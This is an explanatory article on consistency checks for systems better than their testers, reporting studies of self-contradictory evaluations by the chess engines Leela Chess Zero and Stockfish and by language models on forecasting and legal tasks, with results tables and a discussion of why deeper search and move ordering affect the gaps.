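# Consistency failures in superhuman chess engines and language-model judges

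## How can anyone test a system that is better than its testers?

A consistency check tests whether a system's answers to related questions fit together the way the correct answers must. Such checks are useful when nobody can mark the answers one at a time, either because the system is better at the task than any examiner or because nobody can determine the right answer. The clearest cases come from chess. Chess programs, or engines, have long played better than any human. Besides choosing moves, they produce evaluations, which are numerical estimates of who stands better in a position and by how much. No human can say with authority whether a given evaluation from a top engine is right, but people can sometimes show that two of an engine's evaluations cannot both be right. Researchers have applied the same method to language models that decide legal cases.

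Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, ran such tests on Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine. One test involves rotating a position with no pawns and no castling rights by a quarter turn. Rotation doesn't change how kings, queens, rooks, bishops and knights move, so every legal move in the original position has a matching move in the rotated one, and the same is true of every later move in the game. So if White can force a win from one position, White can also force a win from the other.

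Leela's estimates for equivalent positions did not always agree. In two examples from the study, one with a rotated board and one with a mirrored position (White and Black swap setups), the estimated winning chance of the player to move shifted by as much as 69 percentage points. Gaps of that size are rare, but someone who has just learned the rules can see that something is wrong without knowing whether the position is winning. The two boards have the same true value, so at least one of two very different estimates must be badly off.

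### The oracle problem

Software engineers ran into the same difficulty decades ago. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, defines a test oracle as a procedure that distinguishes a program's correct behaviour from its incorrect behaviour, and traces the term to William Howden in 1978. Many programs have an easy oracle. If a program reports where a name appears in a list, a tester can check that position. The oracle problem arises when no such procedure exists or when it is impractical to run. In the early 1980s, the computer scientist Elaine Weyuker wrote about "non-testable programs", by which she meant programs that people write to find answers they don't already have.

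A strong chess engine plays better than any potential tester, so it is unclear on what grounds a tester could call one of its evaluations wrong. *Metamorphic testing of chess engines* (2023), a study of the engine Stockfish 15 on more than 40,000 positions, starts from this problem.

One partial solution is to let the engine play and count its wins. This measures strength over whole games, but winning a game doesn't show that every evaluation the engine made along the way was correct. Another partial solution is to test the engine on positions simple enough that the correct result is known. For endgames with very few pieces, programmers have computed the result of perfect play from every position and stored it in tablebases, but no tablebase covers the middlegame. *Road to Perfection* (Haque, 2021) used tablebases to count Leela's mistakes with three and four pieces on the board.

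A tester could also compare the engine with a second one. Barr and colleagues use the term pseudo-oracle for an independently written program that does the same job. If Leela and Stockfish disagree sharply about a position, at least one of them is wrong. But the error may be in the second engine rather than the one being tested.

The method that Fluri and colleagues adapted avoids this problem by taking both answers from the same program. It comes from *Metamorphic Testing* (1998), in which Chen, Cheung and Yiu objected that testers tended to discard any test that revealed no error, even though its input and output could still help to expose one. They proposed building new inputs from the old ones so that each new output must have a known relation to the old one.

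For example, when a program looks for the shortest route from *x* to *y* in a large network of two-way roads, nobody can easily confirm that the route it returns is the shortest. But the shortest distance from *x* to *y* must equal the shortest distance from *y* to *x*, so a tester can run the program in both directions and compare the results. A tester can also pick any point on the returned route, ask the program for the shortest distances from *x* to that point and from that point to *y*, and check that they add up to the original distance.

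In another example, Chen and colleagues planted a small bug in a program that solves simultaneous linear equations, in the step that chooses which equation to work with next. The program still solved a system of three equations correctly, so putting the solution back into the equations, the check most people would think of, would not reveal the bug. When they exchanged two of the equations, which cannot change the solution, the program reported that there was no solution.

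### The rule, and why a failure proves an error

Fluri and colleagues state the principle for any model at all. Let $f$ be the model, let $x_1, \dots, x_n$ be some inputs, and let $y_1, \dots, y_n$ be the ground truth for them, meaning the correct answers, whether or not anyone knows what they are. A consistency rule consists of two conditions that a human can verify, a condition $P$ on inputs and a condition $Q$ on answers, such that

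$$P(x_1, \dots, x_n) \implies Q(y_1, \dots, y_n).$$

The model is consistent with the rule if the implication still holds, for all inputs, when its own answers $f(x_1), \dots, f(x_n)$ take the place of the true ones. The proof that a violation exposes an error takes two lines:

1. Suppose $P$ holds of the inputs but $Q$ fails for $f(x_1), \dots, f(x_n)$.
2. If every answer were correct, these would be the values $y_1, \dots, y_n$, for which $Q$ holds; so at least one answer is incorrect.

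The argument does not use the value of any $y_i$. The tester only needs to know that $P$ implies $Q$, which for a rotated chessboard follows from the rules of the game.

The study, written three years before the tournament, uses the 2026 football World Cup as an example. Suppose a forecasting model gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning. A team cannot win the cup without surviving the group stage, so the model must give Argentina at least a 50% chance of surviving it. Here $P$ is the condition that the first event (winning the cup) cannot happen without the second (surviving the group stage), and $Q$ is the condition that the first event's probability is no larger than the second's. If the model gives only 40% for the group stage, at least one of its two figures must be wrong, because Argentina's true chance of winning cannot exceed its true chance of surviving the group stage. Both may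 be wrong, and perhaps sensible figures would have been 12% for winning and 90% for the group stage.

The check does not show which answer is wrong. *Metamorphic Testing and Beyond* (Chen, Kuo and colleagues, 2004) makes a similar comparison with a program that computes sines. The program returns 0.8415 for an angle of 57.3 degrees. The sine of an angle equals the sine of 180 degrees minus that angle, so the program should return the same value for 122.7 degrees, but it returns 0.8402. A tester can confirm with a calculator that the first output is correct, but could not tell from the two outputs alone.

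In the World Cup example, "ground truth" has to mean the best probability given the evidence available at the time. Those probabilities obey the inequality too. If ground truth meant the outcome, any forecast of Argentina's chances strictly between 0 and 100% would be wrong, so "wrong on at least one input" would be true of nearly every forecast and hardly worth proving. Chess has a similar problem, because under perfect play every position is a win, a draw or a loss, and an evaluation in between is never exactly right. A wide gap between the evaluations of two equivalent boards is still informative because it sets a minimum error for the worse one.

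For this reason, testers set a threshold and count only gaps above it as consistency failures in an engine.

### Two kinds of relation, and what a check can miss

The chess tests above are invariance checks, in which equivalent inputs should get the same answer. Another invariance check rewords a fact in a legal case without changing its meaning and tests whether the model's verdict stays the same. The World Cup test is an ordering check, which requires only that the answer move in the right direction or stay the same when the question changes in a known way. For example, the forecast time for the men's 100-metre world record should not be higher for a later year than for an earlier one. Similarly, a model that denies a defendant bail should not grant it when the only change is a worse criminal record.

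Ordering checks are more forgiving than checks that compare equivalent inputs. A model passes if it denies bail both before and after someone adds a felony to the defendant's record. It also passes if it grants bail to the defendant with the cleaner record and denies it to the other, however trivial the difference between them. It fails only if it denies bail on the cleaner record and grants it on the worse one. But ordering checks also work when there are no equivalent inputs to compare, and people who disagree about the right bail decision can still agree on which of two otherwise identical records is worse.

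Fluri and colleagues chose mostly "hard" rules, which hold without exception. This makes their method sound, meaning that every failure it finds is a real error, but incomplete, because it can miss errors. For example, an engine that evaluated every position as a dead draw would be useless, yet it would pass the rotation test on any board. Chen and colleagues had taken the same asymmetry from Manuel Blum's earlier work on program checkers, small programs that verify the output of larger ones. A checker's rejection proves that the output is incorrect, but its acceptance does not prove that the output is correct.

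Testers can find more suspicious pairs by giving up some soundness. They can use a looser rule, one that nearly always holds, and have a human review the pairs and discard the false alarms. Some of the study's own tests are partly of this kind. The researchers used a language model to reword legal facts, and although they checked the results by hand, they concede that they may have missed an unsound test.

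The testing literature uses "sound" and "complete" the opposite way from Fluri and colleagues. For Barr and colleagues, a sound oracle accepts only correct behaviour, and a complete oracle accepts all correct behaviour. A check that never raises a false alarm is therefore complete in Barr and colleagues' terms but sound in Fluri and colleagues' terms.

Proving that a model never breaks a rule is usually infeasible. Even verifying that small changes to an input don't change a neural network's output is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently in general. A single counterexample is enough to disprove consistency, so in practice testers search for counterexamples. Interpreting a counterexample in chess requires knowing how the engine produces its evaluation.

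### How an engine arrives at an evaluation

Leela combines a neural network with Monte Carlo tree search, in the style of DeepMind's AlphaZero. The network takes in a position and returns an estimate of the outcome and a weight for each legal move, which roughly indicates how much attention the move deserves. The search builds a tree of positions, starting from the current one. On each pass, it moves down the tree from the current position, favoring moves that have scored well so far or that have a high weight and few visits. When it reaches a position that is not yet in the tree, it runs the network there, adds the position, and carries the estimate back up the path, reversing the sign at each step because what is good for one player is bad for the other. Over many passes, the search visits promising lines more often and the average estimates settle.

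At the end each possible move has a score $q$, the expected outcome, on a scale from −1 (certain loss for the player to move) through 0 (draw) to 1 (certain win). The evaluation of the position is the $q$ of the best move. Leela also estimates $d$, the probability of a draw. Since $q$ is the probability of winning minus the probability of losing, and the probabilities of a win, a draw and a loss add up to one, the winning probability is

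$$\tfrac{1}{2}(q + 1 - d).$$

For example, with $q = 0.3$ and $d = 0.5$, the player to move wins 40% of the time and loses 10%. The 69-point gap in the opening example is a difference in this winning probability, but the study counts failures by differences in $q$. Both quantities matter to the engine's play. *Evaluating superhuman models with consistency checks*, the researchers' plain-language summary on the forum LessWrong, treats the winning probability as the key internal quantity behind Leela's decisions.

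When Leela evaluates two equivalent boards differently, chance plays almost no part, despite the name "Monte Carlo" for its search method. Fluri and colleagues ran Leela deterministically, on a single thread and with the parallel features off, so the same board gets the same evaluation each time, apart from negligible variation in the graphics hardware.

Two identical boards can still be different inputs to an engine if the moves leading to them differ. Leela Chess Zero's *cccc leela komodo event for 3rd place* (2018), a notice about an engine match, warned that the network of that time needed one or two of the preceding moves, as well as the placement of the pieces, to evaluate a position meaningfully.

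Search nodes and depth both measure how much an engine searches. Nodes are the positions it examines, and depth is how many plies it looks ahead, where a ply is one move by one player. The same number of nodes can reach different depths because engines don't examine every possible move. If each position offers about 30 legal moves, examining every line two plies deep takes about 900 positions, and three plies take 27,000. Leela's standard setting in the study was 400 nodes, so it can search more than a move or two ahead only by skipping most of the possible lines.

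Stockfish, the other engine in the study, uses an older approach. It searches through sequences of moves and replies, scores the positions at the ends of these lines, and works backwards on the assumption that each side picks its best option. It keeps the search manageable by pruning, which means that once it finds a reply that refutes a move, it skips the remaining replies because they cannot make the move any better. Its particular method, principal variation search, examines the most promising move in full, runs a quicker test of whether each alternative could beat it, and then fully searches only the alternatives that might.

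Stockfish 15.1 could score the positions at the ends of the lines with either of two evaluators. One is a small neural network called NNUE, which can reuse most of its previous calculation after each move because a single move changes very little on the board. The other, called the classical evaluation, is a formula that human experts wrote by hand.

Both evaluators are fast and crude next to Leela's network. Fluri and colleagues measured how much search Stockfish needs to compensate. They had it play matches of at least 1,000 games against Leela at 400 nodes, adjusting Stockfish's node count until the two scored about equally. Stockfish needed around 81,000 nodes with the small network and around 4.1 million with the hand-written formula. A node clearly involves a different amount of work in each engine.

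Stockfish reports its evaluations in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn's value. This unit is awkward for measuring contradictions because a gap of 400 centipawns can separate a likely win from a likely loss (200 and −200) or one likely win from another (200 and 600). Fluri and colleagues therefore used Stockfish's built-in conversion to win, draw and loss probabilities, and computed $q$ from these. Stockfish's gaps in $q$ still can't be compared directly with Leela's, because Stockfish rounds sufficiently high probabilities up to certainty, which stretches its gaps, while Leela gives a $q$ of exactly 1 or −1 only when it has found a forced checkmate.

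### Which of the tested systems are superhuman

Of the systems tested, only the chess engines are better than their testers. Leela at 400 nodes plays above human level, and judging by the matches, both versions of Stockfish are on a par with it. Fluri and colleagues wanted to test superhuman systems but found few outside games, so they added tasks where correctness is hard to judge for other reasons. A forecast can't be checked until its date arrives. If a court jails a suspect, no one can learn whether he would have offended again if released, and people also dispute what a fair decision would have been.

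| System | Task | Superhuman at it? | What the testers changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leela Chess Zero | Evaluating chess positions | Yes | The board, or the point in the game |
| Stockfish 15.1, both evaluators | Evaluating chess positions | Yes | The same |
| GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 | Forecasting | No; probably worse than people | The wording, the year, or the event in question |
| A classifier built on Legal-BERT | Predicting human-rights violations | Not shown | The wording of one fact in the case |
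| GPT-3.5-turbo | Deciding bail | Not shown | The defendant's criminal record |

The language models date from 2023 or before, and far stronger ones have since replaced them. The two legal tests also check different kinds of consistency. In the human-rights cases, only the wording of the facts changed, so any change in the verdict was inconsistent. In the bail cases, the researchers changed the facts themselves, switching the arrest charge between misdemeanour and felony or altering the number of prior crimes. They then looked for defendants who were denied bail but would be granted it with a worse record.

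## How often do chess engines contradict themselves?

Fluri and colleagues ran four consistency checks on Leela and Stockfish. In each check, the engine evaluated a position, the researchers changed the position in a way that should not affect who is winning, and the engine evaluated the new position. The two evaluations often differed slightly but rarely by much, though the rates varied widely between checks and between engines.

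The researchers compared the engine's evaluations rather than its chosen moves. Moves would be a poorer signal, because two very different evaluations can lead to the same move, and a tiny change in evaluation can switch the engine between equally good moves.

### The four checks

Sometimes a player has only one legal move, for instance when the king is in check and can escape to only one square. The forced-move check uses these positions. The player has nothing to decide, so making the move cannot change the outcome of the game, and the evaluation should be the same before and after. The comparison needs one adjustment, because Leela always scores a position from the point of view of the player to move, and the move passes the turn to the opponent. If $q$ is 0.4 before the forced move, it should be −0.4 afterwards. The size of the disagreement is therefore

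$$|q_{\text{before}} + q_{\text{after}}|.$$

The recommended-move check extends the idea to positions where the player has a choice. The researchers make the engine's preferred move and evaluate the new position. An engine tries to estimate the result of best play by both sides, which includes making the best move, so the estimate should stay about the same. For Leela, the argument holds even if the preferred move is bad. Its evaluation is the $q$ of its preferred move, so the evaluations before and after the move both estimate how the game will end after that move. The later estimate comes from a new search that starts one ply further on.

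This check allows the evaluation to drift slightly. Every game ends at −1, 0 or 1, while a middlegame evaluation usually lies in between, so the evaluation has to change as the uncertainty shrinks. Fluri and colleagues put this unavoidable change at about $1/N$ per ply, where $N$ is the number of plies left, and they do not count changes that small as failures. $1/N$ is 0.025 with 40 plies left and 0.05 with 20 left. The lowest threshold in their results is also 0.05, so some of the recommended-move gaps just above it may be harmless. Drift can't explain a gap of 0.25 unless the game is nearly over.

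A square board can be rotated by 90, 180 or 270 degrees, or reflected across its horizontal axis, its vertical axis or either diagonal. These seven transformations include the quarter turn described earlier. Pawns rule out most of them because they move in only one direction, and castling rules out others because it requires the king and a rook to be on their original squares. The researchers used positions with no pawns or castling rights.

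Position mirroring works on any position, including those with pawns and castling rights. It swaps White's and Black's setups and gives the turn to the other colour. Everything else, such as the right to castle, carries over. The player to move faces the same problem as before with pieces of the other colour, so $q$ should not change.

### The positions

For three of the checks (forced moves, recommended moves and mirroring), the researchers took 400,000 middlegame positions from Caissabase, a database of master games. They avoided openings, which players have studied heavily, and endgames, which tablebases have partly solved. Chess players have no agreed definition of the middlegame, so the researchers combined several. Each position had to come after move 15 and have at least ten pieces on the board, more than five of them neither pawns nor kings. It also had to have either a queen or more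 than six pieces other than pawns and kings.

The board transformations required positions without pawns, which master games seldom reach while many other pieces remain. The researchers therefore generated 200,000 random positions, each with eight pieces, the same four for each side. They applied seven randomly chosen transformations to each position and recorded the largest difference in evaluation. This gave an engine several chances to fail on each position, compared with one in the other checks, which alone would raise the failure rates for board transformations.

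Leela searched 400 nodes for each evaluation. All the experiments with Leela together took 73.5 days of computing time on a single graphics processor.

### Leela's results

The table gives the percentage of positions on which Leela's two evaluations differed by more than each threshold, measured in $q$.

| Check | Positions | > 0.05 | > 0.1 | > 0.25 | > 0.5 | > 0.75 | > 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
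| Board transformations | 200,000 | 20.2% | 6.1% | 0.6% | 0.09% | 0.02% | <0.01% |
| Recommended moves | 400,000 | 19.5% | 2.6% | 0.2% | 0.03% | 0.01% | <0.01% |
| Forced moves | 400,000 | 6.3% | 0.4% | 0.05% | 0.01% | <0.01% | <0.01% |
| Position mirroring | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.07% | 0.01% | <0.01% | 0% | 0% |

A gap of 1 is the difference between a certain draw and a certain win. A gap of 0.5 could mean that 50 percentage points of probability move from a win to a draw, or that 25 points move from a win to a loss. At least one of the two evaluations must be wrong by half the gap or more.

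At the lowest threshold, Leela's evaluations are inconsistent for about a fifth of the board transformations and a fifth of the recommended moves. Most of the gaps between evaluations are small. Only 0.09% of transformed positions (about 180 of 200,000) and 0.03% of recommended moves (about 120 of 400,000) have a gap above 0.5.

That is roughly one recommended move in 3,300. An engine making 25 middlegame moves per game would encounter such a gap about once in 130 games. This estimate is rough because the positions come from games between humans, and Leela's own games may lead to different ones. The rates are for positions drawn at random, and a search that optimises positions to produce disagreement finds large gaps more often.

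Leela does far better on the mirroring check than on any other. Its evaluations differed by more than 0.05 on only 0.4% of positions, about 1,600 out of 400,000, and never by more than 0.75. Fluri and colleagues do not explain why. The result isn't due only to master games being easier for Leela than random pawnless positions, because the forced-move and recommended-move checks used the same database and produced many more failures.

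### What the large failures look like

The study shows one striking failure for each check. The examples with rotated and mirrored boards are those described at the start, where the estimated chance of winning shifts by as much as 69 points. In the forced-move example, Leela's estimate changes drastically after the only legal move.

The recommended-move example comes from a master-level game. With Black to move, Leela recommends Re8, which puts a rook on the square e8, and estimates Black's chance of winning at 68%. After Black plays the move, Leela's estimate falls to 0%. Fluri and colleagues call the move a blunder that gives White a chance to checkmate.

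This failure is more serious than a disagreement about a rotated board, for two reasons. First, in a real game, Leela with the same settings would have played Re8 and detected the mistake too late. Second, the mating opportunity on the board shows that the 68% evaluation was wrong, whereas the consistency check alone shows only that 68% and 0% cannot both be right.

### Stockfish's results

The researchers ran the same checks on Stockfish 15.1, once with NNUE (its small neural network) and once with the classical formula. Each version searched the number of nodes at which it had matched Leela's playing strength. With the classical formula, that was 4.1 million nodes per evaluation, which took so much computation that they cut the 400,000 master-game positions to 200,000.

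| Check | Evaluator | > 0.05 | > 0.1 | > 0.25 | > 0.5 | > 0.75 | > 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board transformations | NNUE | 7.5% | 5.6% | 3.6% | 1.8% | 0.8% | <0.01% |
| Board transformations | Classical | 3.7% | 2.5% | 1.2% | 0.4% | 0.2% | 0% |
| Recommended moves | NNUE | 25.6% | 15.8% | 5.1% | 1.1% | 0.3% | 0.02% |
| Recommended moves | Classical | 17.0% | 8.5% | 1.6% | 0.2% | 0.06% | <0.01% |
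| Forced moves | NNUE | 11.1% | 7.3% | 2.8% | 0.8% | 0.3% | 0.02% |
| Forced moves | Classical | 15.6% | 8.1% | 1.7% | 0.4% | 0.1% | <0.01% |
| Position mirroring | NNUE | 25.0% | 15.3% | 4.7% | 0.9% | 0.2% | 0.01% |
| Position mirroring | Classical | 16.4% | 7.9% | 1.4% | 0.2% | 0.03% | <0.01% |

At the lowest threshold, Stockfish with NNUE fails the mirroring check 25.0% of the time and Leela fails it 0.4% of the time. These rates are not on the same scale, because Stockfish rounds high winning chances up to certainty and Leela does not.

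Suppose that, before rounding, an engine estimates a 48% chance of winning on one board and 95% on an equivalent board, with a draw as the only other possibility. These estimates differ by 0.47 in $q$. If the engine rounds the 95% up to 100%, the difference becomes 0.52 and counts as a gap above 0.5. Rounding can also hide a disagreement. Estimates of 95% and 99% would both become 100%, and the gap would disappear.

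Fluri and colleagues attribute Stockfish's larger share of extreme failures at least partly to this rounding. They also take those failures as evidence that the conversion from centipawns to winning chances is badly calibrated, meaning its probabilities don't match how often such positions are won.

Comparing the checks within a single engine is safer. Leela exceeds the lowest threshold about 50 times as often on recommended moves as on mirrored positions, while for Stockfish with NNUE the two rates are almost equal. Rounding affects every Stockfish check, so it is unlikely to explain this difference between the engines on its own. Leela probably does handle an exchange of colours better than Stockfish does.

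For the board transformations, about a quarter of the Stockfish NNUE gaps above 0.05 are also above 0.5, compared with about one in 220 for Leela. Stockfish's evaluations of these positions tend either to match closely or to differ by a lot. Rounding may well contribute, since it removes small gaps between two winning evaluations and widens the gap between a winning evaluation and a drawn one.

The two versions of Stockfish use the same conversion, so they are easier to compare with each other. They are about equally strong at these settings, yet the classical version has fewer gaps above 0.25 on all four checks. Fluri and colleagues conclude that consistency does not necessarily increase with playing strength. However, the classical version needed about 50 times as many nodes to reach that strength, and more search can itself reduce failures.

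### A separate test of Stockfish

In a separate study, *Metamorphic testing of chess engines*, Manuel Méndez and three colleagues tested Stockfish 15 on about 40,000 positions, searching each to a depth of 10 plies (five moves by each side). They found deviations for every relation they tried. They also ran their tool on the engines Komodo, Houdini and Gull.

Several of their relations resemble the checks above. They exchanged the colours, reflected the board from left to right, reflected pawnless boards across a diagonal, and tested whether an advantage mostly remains after the engine's recommended move. A left-right reflection works even with pawns on the board because the pawns still move in the same direction.

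They also included an ordering check, which the chess experiments of Fluri and colleagues lack. If a tester replaces one of a player's pieces with a better one, such as a rook with a queen, that player's evaluation should not get worse, because a queen can make every move a rook can and more. The rule has rare exceptions, because a queen can stalemate an opponent who would still have a legal move against a rook, and stalemate is a draw.

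Méndez and colleagues kept Stockfish's evaluations in centipawns and dealt with the awkwardness of that unit by using two thresholds together. For evaluations $x$ and $y$, a pair passes if either of these holds:

$$\frac{|x-y|}{|x|+|y|} \le \delta \qquad \text{or} \qquad |x-y| \le \varepsilon.$$

The left condition allows a small difference relative to the size of the evaluations, and the right condition allows a small difference in centipawns. A pair fails only if it breaks both. For example, evaluations of 1,000 and 1,100 centipawns differ by a whole pawn, but either one means an easy win, and their relative difference is only about 0.048. Evaluations of 50 and 150 also differ by a pawn, but the first means a slight edge and the second a comfortable one, and their relative difference is 0.5. With medium thresholds of $\delta = 0.25$ and $\varepsilon = 25$, the first pair passes and the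 second fails.

Martin, Khelladi and colleagues, in *Re-evaluating Metamorphic Testing of Chess Engines* (2025), reran the experiment with the original code, positions and depth, and got very similar percentages. In their rerun, 30.93% of the colour-exchanged pairs failed at the tightest thresholds ($\delta = 0.05$, $\varepsilon = 10$) and 10.48% at the loosest ($\delta = 0.5$, $\varepsilon = 100$). A pair fails at the loosest thresholds only if its two evaluations differ by more than a pawn and either favour opposite sides or differ by more than a factor of three. The ordering check produced very few failures.

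Individual results were less stable than the overall percentages. At the medium thresholds, Méndez and colleagues had reported four failures in the sixth game of the 2021 world championship match between Magnus Carlsen and Ian Nepomniachtchi, but Martin and colleagues found one. Their evaluations were close to the original ones, but small differences, possibly due to a different build of Stockfish, moved some pairs across a threshold.

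The similarity between the 31% and the 25.0% that Fluri and colleagues found for mirroring with NNUE means little, because the thresholds and positions were different. Méndez and colleagues used only about 600 positions from real games, which they mixed with randomly generated positions, endgames and checkmate problems. Martin and colleagues later changed the positions and the depth, and they dispute that the failures reveal faults in Stockfish.

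### Was the tested Leela really superhuman?

In a forum discussion of the study by Fluri and colleagues, a chess player argued that Leela is superhuman at full strength, but that nobody had shown it still is when limited to a few hundred nodes, or even to 1,600. The critic guessed that, under such limits, it plays somewhere between the level of a strong amateur and that of a grandmaster. If so, the failures would still be contradictions, but they would not be evidence about systems that play better than people.

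The critic also tried some of the published examples on a home computer with a similar version of Leela. In the mirrored example, this version rated the same rook move as clearly winning on both boards after about 12,000 nodes, which took a few seconds. The critic thought it odd that the researchers had spent days of computing time on other positions but not a few more seconds on this one.

The researchers replied that specific pairs of positions do not necessarily carry over from one version of Leela to another. Their early exploration suggested other versions would give broadly similar results, but they had not run a proper experiment to confirm this. They answered the main point with estimates of Leela's strength.

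These estimates use Elo ratings, which are based on game results. A player rated 200 points above an opponent should score about three points in four games. No human has reached an official rating of 2,900 at slow time controls. According to the researchers, a 2021 version of Leela was rated about 3,000 with 100 nodes and about 3,300 with 1,000. People who work on Leela also told them that newer versions were probably superhuman with as few as 20 nodes.

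The ratings come from a hobbyist's experiment. In *Stockfish and Lc0, test at different number of nodes*, Marco Meloni (2021) tried to put engines with limited search on a human rating scale. He linked the engines to human ratings through Fruit, an old engine rated 2,830 on a list whose scale rested on hundreds of games between computers and humans. He shortened Fruit's thinking time to make up for his faster computer, played it against Stockfish at various node counts, and then played Stockfish against itself at different node counts to extend the scale. The project took more than 110,000 games, most with very few nodes per move. On this scale, Leela was rated above 2,200 with a single node and around 3,000 with 100.

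The link to human players is therefore indirect, running from Leela through other engines to Fruit, and from Fruit to games people played many years earlier. An error at any step would shift every rating that depends on that step.

Another team's paper, *Designing Skill-Compatible AI* (2024), gave a similar rating of around 3,050 to a smaller Leela network using 1,500 nodes, and described it as superhuman. The network scored 59% against Stockfish 13 at 60,000 nodes. But the paper took Stockfish's human rating from Meloni, so its result does not independently confirm his scale.

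*Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) provides better evidence. It describes a neural network trained to play chess without search. In fast games against people on the website Lichess, the network earned a rating of 2,895, which the paper calls grandmaster level. It also played in a tournament against other engines, with 400 games for each pairing. One of them was Leela, which used 400 rounds of search per move, as in the consistency study, but with a different network. Leela's tournament rating was 2,858, and the searchless network's was 2,299.

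Leela's tournament rating of 2,858 can't be compared with human ratings, because the tournament had its own scale. The same searchless network was rated 2,299 on that scale and 2,895 against people. Leela's 559-point lead over that network corresponds to scoring about 96% against an opponent that is competitive with grandmasters in fast games. This makes the critic's original estimate very hard to defend, although it isn't a direct test against the best humans at slow time controls.

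The critic withdrew most of the objection after a private exchange with one of the researchers. The critic now wrote that Leela's play was "almost certainly superhuman" with hundreds of nodes, up to the 1,600 used in the study, but probably not with a single node.

With one node, Leela doesn't look ahead and plays the move its network favours most. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024) cites a Lichess bot that plays this way and has reached ratings above 2,600, far better than most amateurs but clearly below the best humans. Fluri and colleagues' single-node results therefore don't seem to describe a superhuman system, but their main results all use 400 nodes.

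The evidence of strength also comes only from ordinary chess. Meloni started games from standard openings, as did Ruoss and colleagues, and such games rarely reach positions like the random pawnless ones in the board-transformation check. Leela's failures on master-game positions are therefore better evidence about superhuman play than its 20.2% failure rate on board transformations, even though that rate is its highest.

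It is still unclear how strong Stockfish was in the experiment by Méndez and colleagues. Nobody in the dispute over Leela had rated Stockfish at a depth of 10, and Martin and colleagues say its rating at that depth is uncertain. They point out that a depth of 10 means looking five moves ahead, which a club player can do.

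## Why does an engine disagree with itself, and does more search cure it?

Stockfish's failures at a depth of 10 might come from stopping too early, since a search of only five moves by each side misses a lot. Martin and colleagues interviewed four titled players, two of them grandmasters, and all four said that a depth of 10 was too shallow for any use. One said that the Stockfish on Chess.com searches to a depth of 18 and still makes mistakes. The researchers therefore repeated the experiment with deeper searches, with positions from real games, and with a newer version of Stockfish.

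### Three changes to the experiment

Deeper search did not help on the original positions, which surprised the researchers. Increasing the depth from 10 to 15 or 20 raised the failure rate by 6.9 percentage points when they exchanged the colours and by 5.9 points when they played the engine's recommended move. For left-right reflections, the rate fell by only 1.9 points. These figures are averages over all thresholds, from the tightest to the loosest.

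At a depth of 10, the 600 or so positions from real games failed the colour-exchange check about as often on average as the full set did, but by smaller amounts. Only about 1% failed at the loosest thresholds, compared with about 10% of the full set. Searching to a depth of 20 did help with these positions, lowering the average failure rate by 7.7 points for exchanged colours, 7.2 for recommended moves and 6.9 for left-right reflections.

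Because 600 positions is a small sample, Martin and colleagues also collected 21,000 positions from moves 10, 20, 30 and 40 of Lichess games, played by everyone from amateurs to top grandmasters. At depth 20, an average of 3.4% of the left-right reflections failed, and almost none failed once they allowed a difference of more than 30 centipawns.

The version of Stockfish mattered less. On the original positions at depth 10, Stockfish 16 failed 3.7 points less often than Stockfish 15 for exchanged colours and 0.9 points less often for left-right reflections. At depth 20, its advantage on reflections grew to 5.2 points. On real positions the two versions gave similar results overall, though they could differ a lot on single positions. In one position tested at increasing depths, Stockfish 15 failed at depth 25 and Stockfish 16 passed.

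So deeper search reduces contradictions in positions that people actually play, but not in a collection full of random positions and checkmate problems.

### A contradiction at depth 20

One of the real positions comes from a Magnus Carlsen game. At depth 20, Stockfish 15 evaluated it at +0.66 pawns, a slight advantage for White, since positive numbers favour White whichever side is to move. With the colours exchanged, the evaluation should be −0.66, the same slight advantage for Black. Stockfish gave −2.17, a decisive advantage for Black.

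The two evaluations favour the same player but differ by 1.51 pawns about the size of the advantage. This is a failure even at the loosest thresholds. The difference is more than one pawn, and the relative difference is

$$\frac{217-66}{217+66} \approx 0.53,$$

which is above the limit of 0.5.

Martin and colleagues compared the evaluations of both boards up to a depth of 30. At the medium thresholds, the evaluations disagreed at depths 10 and 11, then agreed at every depth from 12 to 19. They disagreed again at 20, 22 and 24, and agreed from 25 to 30. A tester who stopped at 19 would have seen eight agreements in a row and could reasonably have concluded that the disagreement had been resolved.

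The researchers claim that every position has a depth beyond which such disagreements no longer occur. They let Stockfish search 200 realistic positions for up to 15 minutes each, with no depth limit, and found no exceptions. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the claim holds for every position. The result is compatible with an exception rate of up to about 1.5%, and a disagreement could also return after the 15 minutes, as it did in the Carlsen position after depth 19.

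In principle, enough search would make the engine's evaluations of the two boards match, because a search that reached the end of every possible game would find the true result on both. No computer can search a middlegame position that far.

### How the order of moves changes the score

Stockfish has to examine the legal moves in some order. Martin and colleagues traced most of the disagreements at a depth of 10 to this order.

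Suppose White can play move A or move B, and the engine looks one reply ahead. It searches A first and finds that Black has two replies, evaluated at +3 and +1. Black would choose +1, so A guarantees White at least +1. The engine then searches B and finds that Black's first reply leads to 0. Black can now hold White to 0 after B, so White would prefer A whatever the other replies lead to, and the engine can skip them. This method is called alpha-beta pruning, where alpha is White's guaranteed minimum and beta is the corresponding limit set by Black.

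If the engine starts with B, it has no guaranteed minimum yet and must examine all of Black's replies. This takes more work, but the engine still arrives at +1 when it gets to A. Alpha-beta pruning alone therefore gives the same score in any move order.

The score can change because Stockfish also takes riskier shortcuts. For example, it searches moves late in the list less deeply, and repeats the search in full only if the quick search scores the move above the best found so far. Suppose A is worth +0.5 at any depth. B looks like +0.3 in a quick search, but a full search finds a winning combination and gives +1.5.

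1. If A comes first, the engine searches it in full and gets +0.5. It then searches B quickly and gets +0.3, which isn't good enough to justify a full search. The position's score is +0.5.
2. If B comes first, the engine searches it in full and gets +1.5. It then searches A quickly, gets +0.5 and drops it. The position's score is +1.5.

The same engine has given the same position two scores that differ by a full pawn. In a real search, such differences can occur at thousands of points in the tree, and each score helps to set the limits the engine uses to choose what to skip next. Martin and colleagues similarly say that the early estimates are rough and that pruning amplifies their errors.

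Reflecting the board changes the order in which an engine lists moves, because that order depends on how the engine numbers the squares. Suppose it works from the a-file on the left to the h-file on the right, and White can push a pawn from c3 to c4 or another from f3 to f4. The c-pawn's move comes first. A left-right reflection swaps the two pawns' files, so the move that was first is now second.

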